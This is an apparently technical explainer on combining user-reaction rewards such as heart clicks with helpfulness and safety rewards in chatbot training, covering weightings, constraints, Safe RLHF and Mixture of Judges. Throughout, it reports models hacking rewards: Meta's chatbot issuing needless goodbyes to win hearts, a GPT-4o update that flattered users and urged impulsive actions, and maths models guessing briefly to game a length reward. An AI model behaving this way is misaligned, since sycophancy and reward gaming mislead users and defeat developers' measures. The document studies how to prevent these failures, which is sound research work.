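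To test how often reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions and added to each either a user's mistaken belief or a user's unjustified challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, it generated 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N increased, best-of-N sampling chose more sycophantic replies on those prompts and more accurate ones on the rest. Preference training therefore makes sycophancy worse on a large minority of questions where the user is wrong, but not on all of them.

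These were general reward models, but training one with the user's interests in mind does not fully solve the problem. *Who's in Charge?* found that a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies still sometimes preferred replies more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as happens with every heart and thumbs-up. They suggest that raters favour replies that match their own beliefs. A user who holds a mistaken belief therefore has a reason to reward agreement with it, while an annotator who does not share the mistake has no such reason. They did not test the conjecture. A direct test would have users and strangers rate the same replies, and then compare how often each group rewards agreement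 with a user's false belief.

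## Weighting several rewards against each other

A company whose users reward flattery can add other rewards that count against it. A helpfulness score may be lower for an empty compliment, and a safety score may be lower for advice to skip medication. The company must then decide how much weight to give each reward. Meta has published the weights it tried for heart reactions. OpenAI has described a ChatGPT update in which a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped upset the balance between rewards.

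### One sum or separate prompts

The simplest arrangement is a weighted sum. Every reward model scores every reply, and training tries to raise

R(x, y) = w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · safety + w₃ · hearts,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the objective weights. Leave safety aside for a moment and suppose that helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3. A useful answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts gets a total of 0.69. A needless goodbye that scores 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.34, so training favours the useful answer.

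A developer can instead give each reward its own prompts. The helpfulness model scores replies to one set of prompts, the safety model scores replies to another, and the reaction predictor scores replies to a third. Each set produces its own update g, the direction in which the parameters should move to raise that set's reward. The weights then multiply the updates instead of the scores:

total update = w₁ · g₁ + w₂ · g₂ + w₃ · g₃.

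Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) argue for this arrangement in *The Perfect Blend*. They point out that a reward weighted 90% for helpfulness and 10% for harmlessness may work well for ordinary requests but still lead to risky answers to dangerous ones. With separate prompts, only the safety model judges replies to a request for help with a bomb, and it does not affect replies to a question about a date in history.

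The drawback appears when one of the rewards is easy to hack. A reply to a hearts prompt is scored only on hearts, so the goodbye above outscores the useful answer by 0.9 to 0.2. Lowering the hearts weight shrinks the update in favour of the goodbye but doesn't change which reply scores higher. Training on the helpfulness prompts can counteract this indirectly, because the same parameters produce the replies to all prompts and habits learned on the helpfulness prompts carry over.

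Han and colleagues at Meta paired P[Love] with prompts from real traffic, the helpfulness model with instruction and reasoning prompts, and the safety model with adversarial prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies. The main text describes the three objectives as separate tasks, although the appendix calls the method "linear mixing", which could suggest a weighted sum of scores. In the framework they adapted from Xu and colleagues, the weights multiply the updates from each task. A needless goodbye in reply to a prompt from real traffic could therefore win on its P[Love] score alone.

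### Meta's experiment with three weights

The baseline, moderate and aggressive versions of Meta's chatbot all started from the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 70B, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each round of training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples and took one to two days on 256 high-end processors. The team then compared the three versions in a live A/B test.

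| Version | Hearts weight | Live hearts, compared with baseline | Average P[Love] score | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

The helpfulness score is the average score the helpfulness model gives on a fixed set of prompts. Safety violations and false refusals are percentages, each measured on its own set of test prompts.

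Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages have little meaning, because a preference model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's preferences unchanged but turn the 16% into about 2%. The gaps between scores are more informative. Under the formula for preference models, a gap of 0.07 gives the baseline's reply about a 52% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.25 gives it 56%. That is a modest loss on a typical prompt, although the average could hide a few prompts where the replies became much worse.

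The comparison may also overstate the baseline's lead in helpfulness. The team measured helpfulness with a reward model that all three versions had been trained on, the baseline most heavily, so some of the lead could come from replies that this model overrates. Ratings from people not involved in the training would show how much of the 0.25 was a real loss in helpfulness.

Raising the hearts weight also reduced the share of weight on the other rewards. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.3 for hearts, helpfulness had about 54% of the total instead of 70%, and safety had 23% instead of 30%. Han and colleagues explain the trade-off by a fixed optimisation budget, in which more effort on hearts leaves less for everything else. On that account, the aggressive version lost nearly a quarter of its helpfulness training, and some of its drop in helpfulness would have happened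 whatever replaced that training. A control version that gave the same share of the weight to a harmless extra task could have separated this effect from the effect of rewarding hearts.

The team generally found that hearts correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety. Yet helpfulness fell with each increase in the hearts weight, while safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and no further in the aggressive one. The steady fall in helpfulness could be explained by its shrinking share of the total weight. It would also fit the earlier argument about selection, since two scores can agree on ordinary replies but disagree on the extreme ones that training selects.

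The change in safety is too small to say much about. Distinguishing 1.4 points from chance would have taken roughly 4,000 prompts per version if each version had answered a separate random sample, and fewer if they had all answered the same prompts. The moderate version also refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it had become somewhat more likely to comply with requests of every kind. The aggressive version had almost as many violations as the moderate one without the same reduction in false refusals.

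Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a healthy balance, and found that training several versions with different weights effectively limited over-optimisation. This is sensible practice, but it depends on someone noticing the damage. At Meta, people reading the transcripts noticed the "bye" replies in the aggressive version. Its helpfulness score also fell, but the drop did not show what was wrong.

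### How firm the A/B result is

Hearts are so rare that even a large test collects few of them. The published calculation uses one million prompts per version and a baseline rate of 0.1%. That means about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The moderate version's lead of 97 hearts has a p-value of 0.034, meaning that if the two versions were equally good at attracting hearts, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3.4% of the time. The aggressive version's p-value is about four in a billion, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the baseline is 18.7% to 37.4%.

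Han and colleagues calculated these figures by treating every prompt as independent, as if each came from a different person. But Meta assigned users to versions, and one user can send many prompts. People who like leaving hearts tend to leave several, so a few such users who land in the same group by chance can raise its total. The published intervals are therefore too narrow.

Suppose that everyone who leaves hearts leaves exactly two. The number of independent events is then half the number of hearts, and the intervals widen by a factor of √2. The moderate version's increase would lie between about −3% and 22%, so it may not be real. The aggressive version's increase would lie between about 15% and 41%. It is fairly secure, because it would lose statistical significance only if each of these users left about nine hearts. Meta could settle the question by calculating the uncertainty across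 users instead of prompts.

Another problem is that Meta measured hearts per message, and the aggressive version sometimes ended conversations early. If a user would leave one heart at the end of a ten-reply conversation, but the chatbot says goodbye after eight replies and receives the same heart, the rate per message rises by 25%. Shorter conversations could therefore account for some of the 28%. Hearts per user would be a better measure, because random assignment makes the groups of users comparable, while the chatbot affects how many messages they send.

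The live results also help show how far the policies exploited errors in P[Love]. Average P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, compared with live increases of 9.7% and 28%. We would expect this gap if training had favored some replies that P[Love] overrated, but chance could also explain it, because both predicted increases fall within the confidence intervals for the live ones. The comparison is rough because oversampling distorts raw P[Love] scores, but there is little sign of large-scale exploitation.

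### Rewards on different scales

In a weighted sum, a reward's influence on training depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, because a reward only affects training if its scores differ between replies. P[Love] scores average about 0.02, whereas scores from a preference model for helpfulness can vary by a whole point. If the standard deviation is 1 for helpfulness and 0.02 for P[Love], weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give them influences of 0.7 and 0.006. P[Love] would then have less than 1% as much influence as helpfulness, despite having 30% of the weight.

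With the opposite imbalance, a side objective can dominate training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies this in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that subtracts the group's average from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1. The training signal then has a correlation of 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20 with the first reward and 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98 with the second, so the policy learns almost entirely from the reward that varies more.

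In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. The model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, until it stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English instead. Its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model acting as judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time.

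Ichihara and colleagues solve this by standardising each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that rewards with large and small spreads have roughly equal influence. The resulting model kept its accuracy, made slightly more readable translations than the untrained model, and won 69% of the comparisons. Fixing the scales in advance from earlier data also prevented the hack, so having a reasonable scale mattered more than this particular method.

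For user reactions, however, equal influence may be the wrong aim. Suppose that a user asks about a spreadsheet formula, and four replies have P[Love] scores of 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.012. The user is unlikely to leave a heart on any of them. Standardising gives the last reply a score of +1.5 and the others −0.5. P[Love] scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same values. A trivial difference, perhaps due to an exclamation mark, then counts as much as a large one, and the hearts reward has as much influence as the other rewards even in conversations where hearts hardly matter. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can cause trouble when one objective matters more than another, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others.

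Xu and colleagues use a different common scale. They convert a reply's score into the estimated probability that it beats a reference reply to the same prompt:

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference reply)).

This suits preference models, because the gap between their scores already has that meaning, but it doesn't suit raw predictions of rare reactions. If P[Love] gives a reply 0.05 and the reference 0.02, the formula returns 0.507, barely more than an even chance, although the reply's predicted chance of receiving a heart is more than twice the reference's. A developer combining different kinds of reward model therefore has to know what each model's scores mean.

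### Rewards that are easy to earn

Two rewards with the same scale and spread can still compete unequally when one is easier to earn. A cheerful tone, for example, is easier to learn than correct answers. Experiments on mathematics problems show how this affects the weights, using one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. A reward for heart reactions would, like the reward for brevity, be the easier one to earn.

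In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems correctly and to keep its answers under 4,000 tokens. They held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A lower weight should have allowed more long answers, but with the GRPO training algorithm, the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test changed by less than half a percentage point at 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. A developer who tried a few moderate weights might wrongly conclude that the two objectives did not conflict.

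Their own method standardises each reward separately, as *MO-GRPO* does, and then standardises the total across the whole training batch. This corrects a loss of information in GRPO. When one of two replies earns neither reward, GRPO gives the pair values of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other reply earns one reward or both, so a reply that is both correct and short gets no more credit than one that is only short. With separate standardisation, earning both rewards gives +1.41. The change improved accuracy on most of the team's tests, but it did not make moderate weights reliable.

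Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, report much worse failures. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. Trained on correctness alone, the model solved 48% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. With equal weights, it stopped working through the problems, wrote only a final guess of about nine tokens, and solved 14%. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for length, it still solved only 20%. Standardising the two rewards separately did not help either, and the model solved 15%.

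Standardising rewards can cancel their weights altogether. Suppose all four sampled answers to a hard problem are wrong and one of them is short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. GRPO subtracts the average of 0.025 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.05, which gives the short answer +1.5. Raising the weight to 0.5 scales the average and standard deviation by the same factor, so the short answer still gets +1.5. On such problems, only the brevity reward differs between answers, so it determines the update whatever its weight. Each update then makes short guesses more common, which leaves fewer correct answers to reward in the next round.

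A safe weight for one model may also fail for another. In a second test, Li and colleagues rewarded answers that were negative numbers, to imitate a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, every weight they tried between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to negative answers almost 100% of the time. Smaller weights only delayed this. In a 4-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.1 did no visible harm.

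Helpfulness is scored on a scale, so replies to a user's question will seldom tie as exactly as four wrong answers do. Their scores can be nearly equal when a message is unclear or asks for nothing, as when Meta's chatbot kept saying goodbye. A weighted sum would have included a helpfulness score for those farewells, but if the algorithm also standardised the totals, small differences in warmth could still have decided the result.

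Both teams got better results by giving the easy reward only to replies that had also earned the hard one. With this rule, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 45% of the problems, and its answers were a third shorter than when it was rewarded for correctness alone. The rule works because it stops brevity from making up for a wrong answer, which no choice of weights can do.

### The balanced reply that no weighting selects

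Even with accurate rewards on a common scale, a weighted sum cannot reach every sensible compromise. Imagine that someone asks a chatbot whether their short story is ready to send to a magazine. The chatbot has three possible replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Hearts |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the story's faults, without a kind word | 1 | 0 |
| Some encouragement and the most important fault | 0.45 | 0.45 |
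| Enthusiastic praise, with no mention of any fault | 0 | 1 |

Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on hearts. The list of faults then scores w, the praise scores 1 − w, and the balanced reply scores 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 whatever the weight. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme replies always beats the balanced one. As the developer raises the weight on hearts, the highest-scoring reply switches from pure criticism to pure praise at w = 0.5.

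Applying each reward to its own set of prompts leads to the same outcome in a different way. The list of faults scores highest when this request is among the helpfulness prompts, and the praise scores highest when it is among the hearts prompts, so the balanced reply never scores highest under either reward.

Whether the balanced reply can win depends on its scores. If it scored 0.55 on both counts, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. With a score of 0.45 on both, it loses because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes, whose midpoint scores 0.5 on both. A weighted sum can pick only options that no mixture of the others beats.

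If the company cares about what each user gets, the average across users is the wrong thing to maximise. A chatbot that chose at random between the extremes, each half the time, would average 0.5 on both rewards, which is higher than the balanced reply scores. But half the writers would receive criticism without encouragement, and the other half would send off a story with a serious fault that the chatbot hadn't mentioned.

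Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that reward weights are an unreliable control because rewards differ in scale and calibration, and because conflicting rewards compete within each update. Their method instead trains a separate policy for each reward, all sharing most of their parameters, and one more policy that specialises in replies that do badly on any of the rewards. To choose each token, the system adds up the reward policies' scores for each candidate, each multiplied by a weight, and subtracts the failure policy's score.

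Subtracting the failure policy can make the balanced reply score higher than the extreme ones. Suppose that each reward has a weight of 0.55 and that a reply scoring zero on either reward incurs a penalty of 0.1. The two extreme replies then score 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 each, and the balanced one scores 0.55 × 0.45 × 2 ≈ 0.5. The company can also change the weights after training, so it could reduce the hearts policy's weight on the day it discovered a hack. But every token takes several times as much computation, because each policy has to process it.

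The method had the best overall score on science questions with three small models, although its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.6 to 17.8 points. Those tests rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. Liang and colleagues also report good results for helpfulness and safety, but did not use a reward from real users.

### How the GPT-4o update tipped the balance

Companies sometimes change the balance between rewards unintentionally. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It was the latest in a series of updates meant to improve the model's personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

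The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

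Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same, as happened to helpfulness in Meta's experiment. OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far the primary reward's share fell.

Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but the effects of such changes can add up. Suppose the original rewards score a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.12 points towards flattery. With any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.18 points, so the model gives it. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06 points, and only a test of the combination could reveal the problem.

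OpenAI tested the combination before release. Its standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

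By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is strong evidence that a harmful change can do well in A/B tests, but weaker evidence about what caused the harm. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change may have played a part. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. To isolate the effect of the thumbs feedback, the company would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models. Meta's experiment is better evidence about cause, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

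After the rollback, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release as safety problems do. The company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

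These rules add a check after training that a good score with users cannot override, but they leave the balance of rewards unchanged. How well the check works will depend on whether testers can recognise a problem they have not met before, and whether managers will accept their judgement when users seem happy.

### Safety data on other prompts

Another obvious response to a harmful reward is to add more safety training. Williams and colleagues tried this in their experiments with simulated users. They took two public collections of replies that annotators had compared, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each comparison into a good example and a bad one. They mixed these examples into every round of training, alongside the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

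Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the model's harmful encouragement of users in the therapy setting. The model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity still improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the extra safety training had worked.

A likely explanation is that the safety examples and the user ratings applied to different conversations. The safety examples taught the policy to refuse or take care in situations like those in the public collections, which are closer to the public tests than to a therapy session. In the therapy conversations, the user's rating was still the only signal, and it favoured encouragement. A policy that can tell the two situations apart can be careful in one and encouraging in the other, so even three safety examples for every simulated user rating may not change what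 it does in a therapy session.

Meta's arrangement has the same weakness. Han and colleagues knew that P[Love] gave low scores to some correct refusals, and they relied on the safety reward to compensate. But the safety reward applied to adversarial prompts, while P[Love] alone scored replies to the everyday prompts taken from user traffic. They also measured safety violations on a separate set of safety prompts. To find out whether training on hearts had made everyday conversations less safe, Meta would also have had to check the safety of replies to the everyday prompts.

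## Constraints and vetoes in place of weights

A weight sets an exchange rate between objectives. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on hearts, a reply that loses one point of helpfulness can make up for it with 2.3 points of hearts. A constraint is a limit that a reply or policy must meet, and no number of hearts can make up for failing to meet it. A company might require every reply to score at least 0.4 for helpfulness and compare hearts only among the replies that pass.

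This rule would help in the short-story writer's case, where no weighting selected the balanced reply. Enthusiastic praise scores 0 for helpfulness and fails. The list of faults and the balanced reply both pass, and the balanced reply wins because it scores higher on hearts.

The limit has to apply to every reply, though. If the chatbot only has to average 0.4 for helpfulness, it can praise 60% of writers and give the other 40% a bare list of faults. It then averages 0.6 for hearts, compared with 0.45 for the balanced reply.

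### A weight that adjusts itself

Let r be the reward, such as the predicted probability of a heart, and let c be a cost, such as 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. If d is the highest average cost the company will accept, the constrained problem is to

maximise the average of r(x, y), subject to: the average of c(x, y) ≤ d.

Reinforcement learning raises a single number, so developers usually fold the limit into the reward. The standard way to do this is the Lagrangian,

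L(π, λ) = average r − λ · (average c − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum in which the cost counts λ times as much as the reward. But λ changes during training. After each batch, the training program measures the average cost and sets

new λ = max(0, λ + a · (average c − d)),

where a is a step size. Suppose that the limit is 1% unsafe replies and a is 10. If 5% of a batch is unsafe, λ rises by 0.4, so safety counts for more in the next update. If only 0.5% is unsafe, λ falls by 0.05 and hearts count for more. Ideally, λ settles where the policy just meets the limit.

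The developer therefore chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a weight, which is easier to explain and to check. But a limit on average harm also permits harm up to that limit. An unsafe reply still improves the training objective whenever it adds more than λ to the reward, so training tends to produce unsafe replies up to the 1% limit, in the conversations where they raise the reward most. In the experiments with simulated users, those were conversations with the few users who rewarded encouragement to gamble or steal. The average could stay within the limit while those few users received harmful replies all the time.

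### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds.

Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give a single overall verdict.

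The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. A limit needs a fixed point to measure from, and rankings determine only the gaps between scores. The cost model therefore also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, with an added penalty of

- −ln σ(C) for a harmful reply
- −ln σ(−C) for a harmless reply

where C is the predicted cost. This puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. Read as a probability, a cost of 0 means a 50% chance that the reply is harmful, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

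During training, the program kept a running average of the cost and used it to adjust λ. It also divided each update by 1 + λ, so a larger λ changed the balance without making the whole update bigger. At λ = 1 the two objectives count equally, and at λ = 3 safety has three quarters of the weight. The average cost had to stay at or below 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful than the original. These results cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because from the second round the team also wrote new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and trained on those.

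A comparison with fixed weights is better evidence for the constraint itself. The team tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights each improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but, as judged by GPT-4, still improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did. The multiplier has an advantage over any fixed weight because the right balance changes as the model becomes safer.

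Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible reply. Three replies with a cost of −6 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, so a model could meet the stricter limit on the average even if one reply in four was plainly harmful.

The cost in Safe RLHF is also a learned score that a policy can exploit. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test replies correctly as safe or unsafe. Training on heart reactions under such a limit would still reward popular replies that the cost model wrongly rates as safe. Safe RLHF covered only single exchanges, so it did not test for harm that builds up over a long conversation.

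### Making the limit hold

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the limit more reliable or the training simpler. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, because the policy and the multiplier change at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

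GRPO's standardisation can cancel a multiplier, just as it can cancel an objective weight, so raising the multiplier does not always enforce a limit more strongly. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts GRPO and aims to make enforcement stronger as the multiplier rises.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes, without changing its parameters. This could suit a company that discovers a hack after release, because the company could tighten the limit without retraining. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to training on user reactions. It proposes a reward that combines engagement, emotional fit and safety, with a separate limit on cost. Because the limit protects safety and the reward also includes it, a policy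 that had met the limit would still gain from becoming safer.

### Capping a reward where it stops being informative

Constraints can also limit the reward that a policy is likely to hack. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) take the proxy score at which quality peaks on the over-optimisation curve, which they call the "proxy point", and train the policy to reach but not exceed it.

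They tested the idea on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by having it write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched what a person had actually said next. The other measured whether the line had the same purpose as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other measures of language quality and variety as a substitute for human judgment.

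The team first trained models on each reward alone and recorded the score at which the stand-in for quality peaked. It then used these peaks to estimate the best combination of the two scores. This combination differed from the separate peaks because the rewards were correlated, so raising one also affected the other. Training toward the estimated combination gave better results than training toward the separate peaks.

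In the most successful version, the policy had to stay as close as possible to the original model while both rewards hit their targets exactly. Each reward had a multiplier that could range from −1 to 1. When a reward was below its target, its multiplier became positive and training pushed the reward up; when it overshot, the multiplier became negative and training pushed it back down. With an ordinary objective weight, training keeps rewarding a higher score however high the score already is.

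Requiring each reward to reach at least its target worked almost as well, although one reward continued to rise past its peak. A third version maximised the weighted sum, and its only constraint was that no reward could exceed its target. It respected the caps but performed worse than the other two versions. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Simply putting a ceiling on the hearts reward may therefore not be the best way to use a cap.

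The targets have to be fairly accurate. When the team set them 10% too low, the model improved quickly at first but levelled off at a lower quality. When they were 10% too high, the model over-optimised. When training ran three times as long as planned, the constrained method was more stable than fixed weights, which can be wrong for a long run if they were tuned for a short one.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt the method with a reward model based on a language model and found that the multipliers reacted too slowly. The function that kept them between −1 and 1 caused the delay, so they stayed high for too long after a reward had reached its target. Cutting them off at −1 and 1 instead made them respond faster. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies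 produced during training, while a company deploys the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method with a convergence proof for the last policy.

For hearts, finding the peak is the harder problem, because someone has to measure true quality at least occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues showed that a search during a single training run can find good targets, but the search still needs that measurement. Live hearts would have failed as the measure in Meta's experiment, because they were still rising in the version that kept saying goodbye, so the cap would have allowed it.

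### Mixture of Judges

Mixture of Judges, a 2024 framework by Xu and colleagues, checks individual replies instead of averages. A set of judges marks each reply pass or fail. Some judges are simple programs that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, run code or count paragraphs. Others are language models that check for unsafe content, factual errors or refusals of harmless requests. A reply that fails any judge counts as a violation, whatever its reward.

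Each kind of prompt has its own reward model, judges and training settings. The team lets the policy move further from its starting point on mathematics and coding prompts, where the judges are precise, than on general chat, where they are less precise. The policy also writes more candidate replies to mathematics and coding prompts.

One of the framework's three training algorithms is CRRAFT, short for "calibrated regularized reward ranking finetuning", which Meta also used for its heart experiment. It works as follows:

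1. The policy writes several replies to a prompt.
2. The judges remove every reply that breaks a rule.
3. The program removes replies that have become much more probable than they were under the original model.
4. The reward model picks the highest-scoring reply from those left. If none is left, a reply prepared in advance takes its place, provided it passes the judges; otherwise the program skips the prompt.
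5. The policy trains to imitate the chosen reply, with more emphasis the more likely that reply is to beat the prepared one.

Suppose someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine, and four replies have predicted rates of heart reactions of 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If the top-scoring reply tells the user to stop and a safety judge fails it, the policy learns from the reply that scored 0.05. The first reply would be rejected even if it had scored 0.99. The method needs no multiplier, so it avoids the instability of adjusting one during training.

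CRRAFT discards replies that violate a constraint instead of punishing them. Discarding caused trouble at Cursor because broken attempts at hard tasks avoided the penalty that proper attempts could earn. CRRAFT has no such penalty to avoid, because it trains only on replies that it makes more likely. But the policy learns nothing about how bad a rejected reply was. Another algorithm in the framework gives violations a reward of zero and then subtracts the batch average, so they become less likely.

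Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on five tasks at once. One task was to please human annotators, who chatted with the model and marked each reply as liked or disliked. Compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the framework improved results by 7.4% on a test of general chat, 12.5% on a harder test of reasoning and 5% on a coding test. The clearest sign that the framework limits reward hacking is that the PPO model got much worse at coding after a certain number of steps, while the models trained with judges continued to improve.

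Code is a favourable case because a program can run it to test whether it works, whereas no program can establish whether a compliment was deserved. Xu and colleagues also choose their judges using what they already know about each reward model's weaknesses, so an unanticipated hack will pass. Meta's heart experiment used the framework's algorithm, but its published design contains no check for needless goodbyes, and these became more frequent. Han and colleagues conclude that future training may need "hard boundaries" against hacking the user signal.

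### Hearts only for helpful replies

Han and colleagues suggest one such boundary but did not test it. They would reward hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness. They expect that the model could then still say goodbye when the user is leaving, but would not do so at every turn.

One way to write the rule is

reward = P[Love] if H ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where H is the estimated probability that the reply is more helpful than a reference reply to the same prompt. Comparing with a reference is useful because a raw helpfulness score of 1.2 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. With invented scores, the rule works like this:

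| What the user writes | Reply | H | P[Love] | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks and good night | A warm farewell | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Thanks and good night | An offer of more help | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A question about a lost parcel | A warm farewell | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| A question about a lost parcel | Instructions for tracing it | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Selecting replies by P[Love] alone would favor the farewell both times, while the rule keeps it only where it fits. The rule also fixes a weakness of Meta's experiment, in which replies to everyday prompts were scored for hearts but not for helpfulness. The mathematics experiments followed the same logic by rewarding a short answer only when it was correct. They worked well, but in those experiments a program could check correctness exactly.

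The rule would probably be least reliable for replies to gibberish and other unclear messages, where Meta saw the most repeated farewells. No reply to such a message is very useful, so a farewell might have an H of 0.49 or 0.51 more or less by chance, and if it passes, it beats the other replies because it is warmer.

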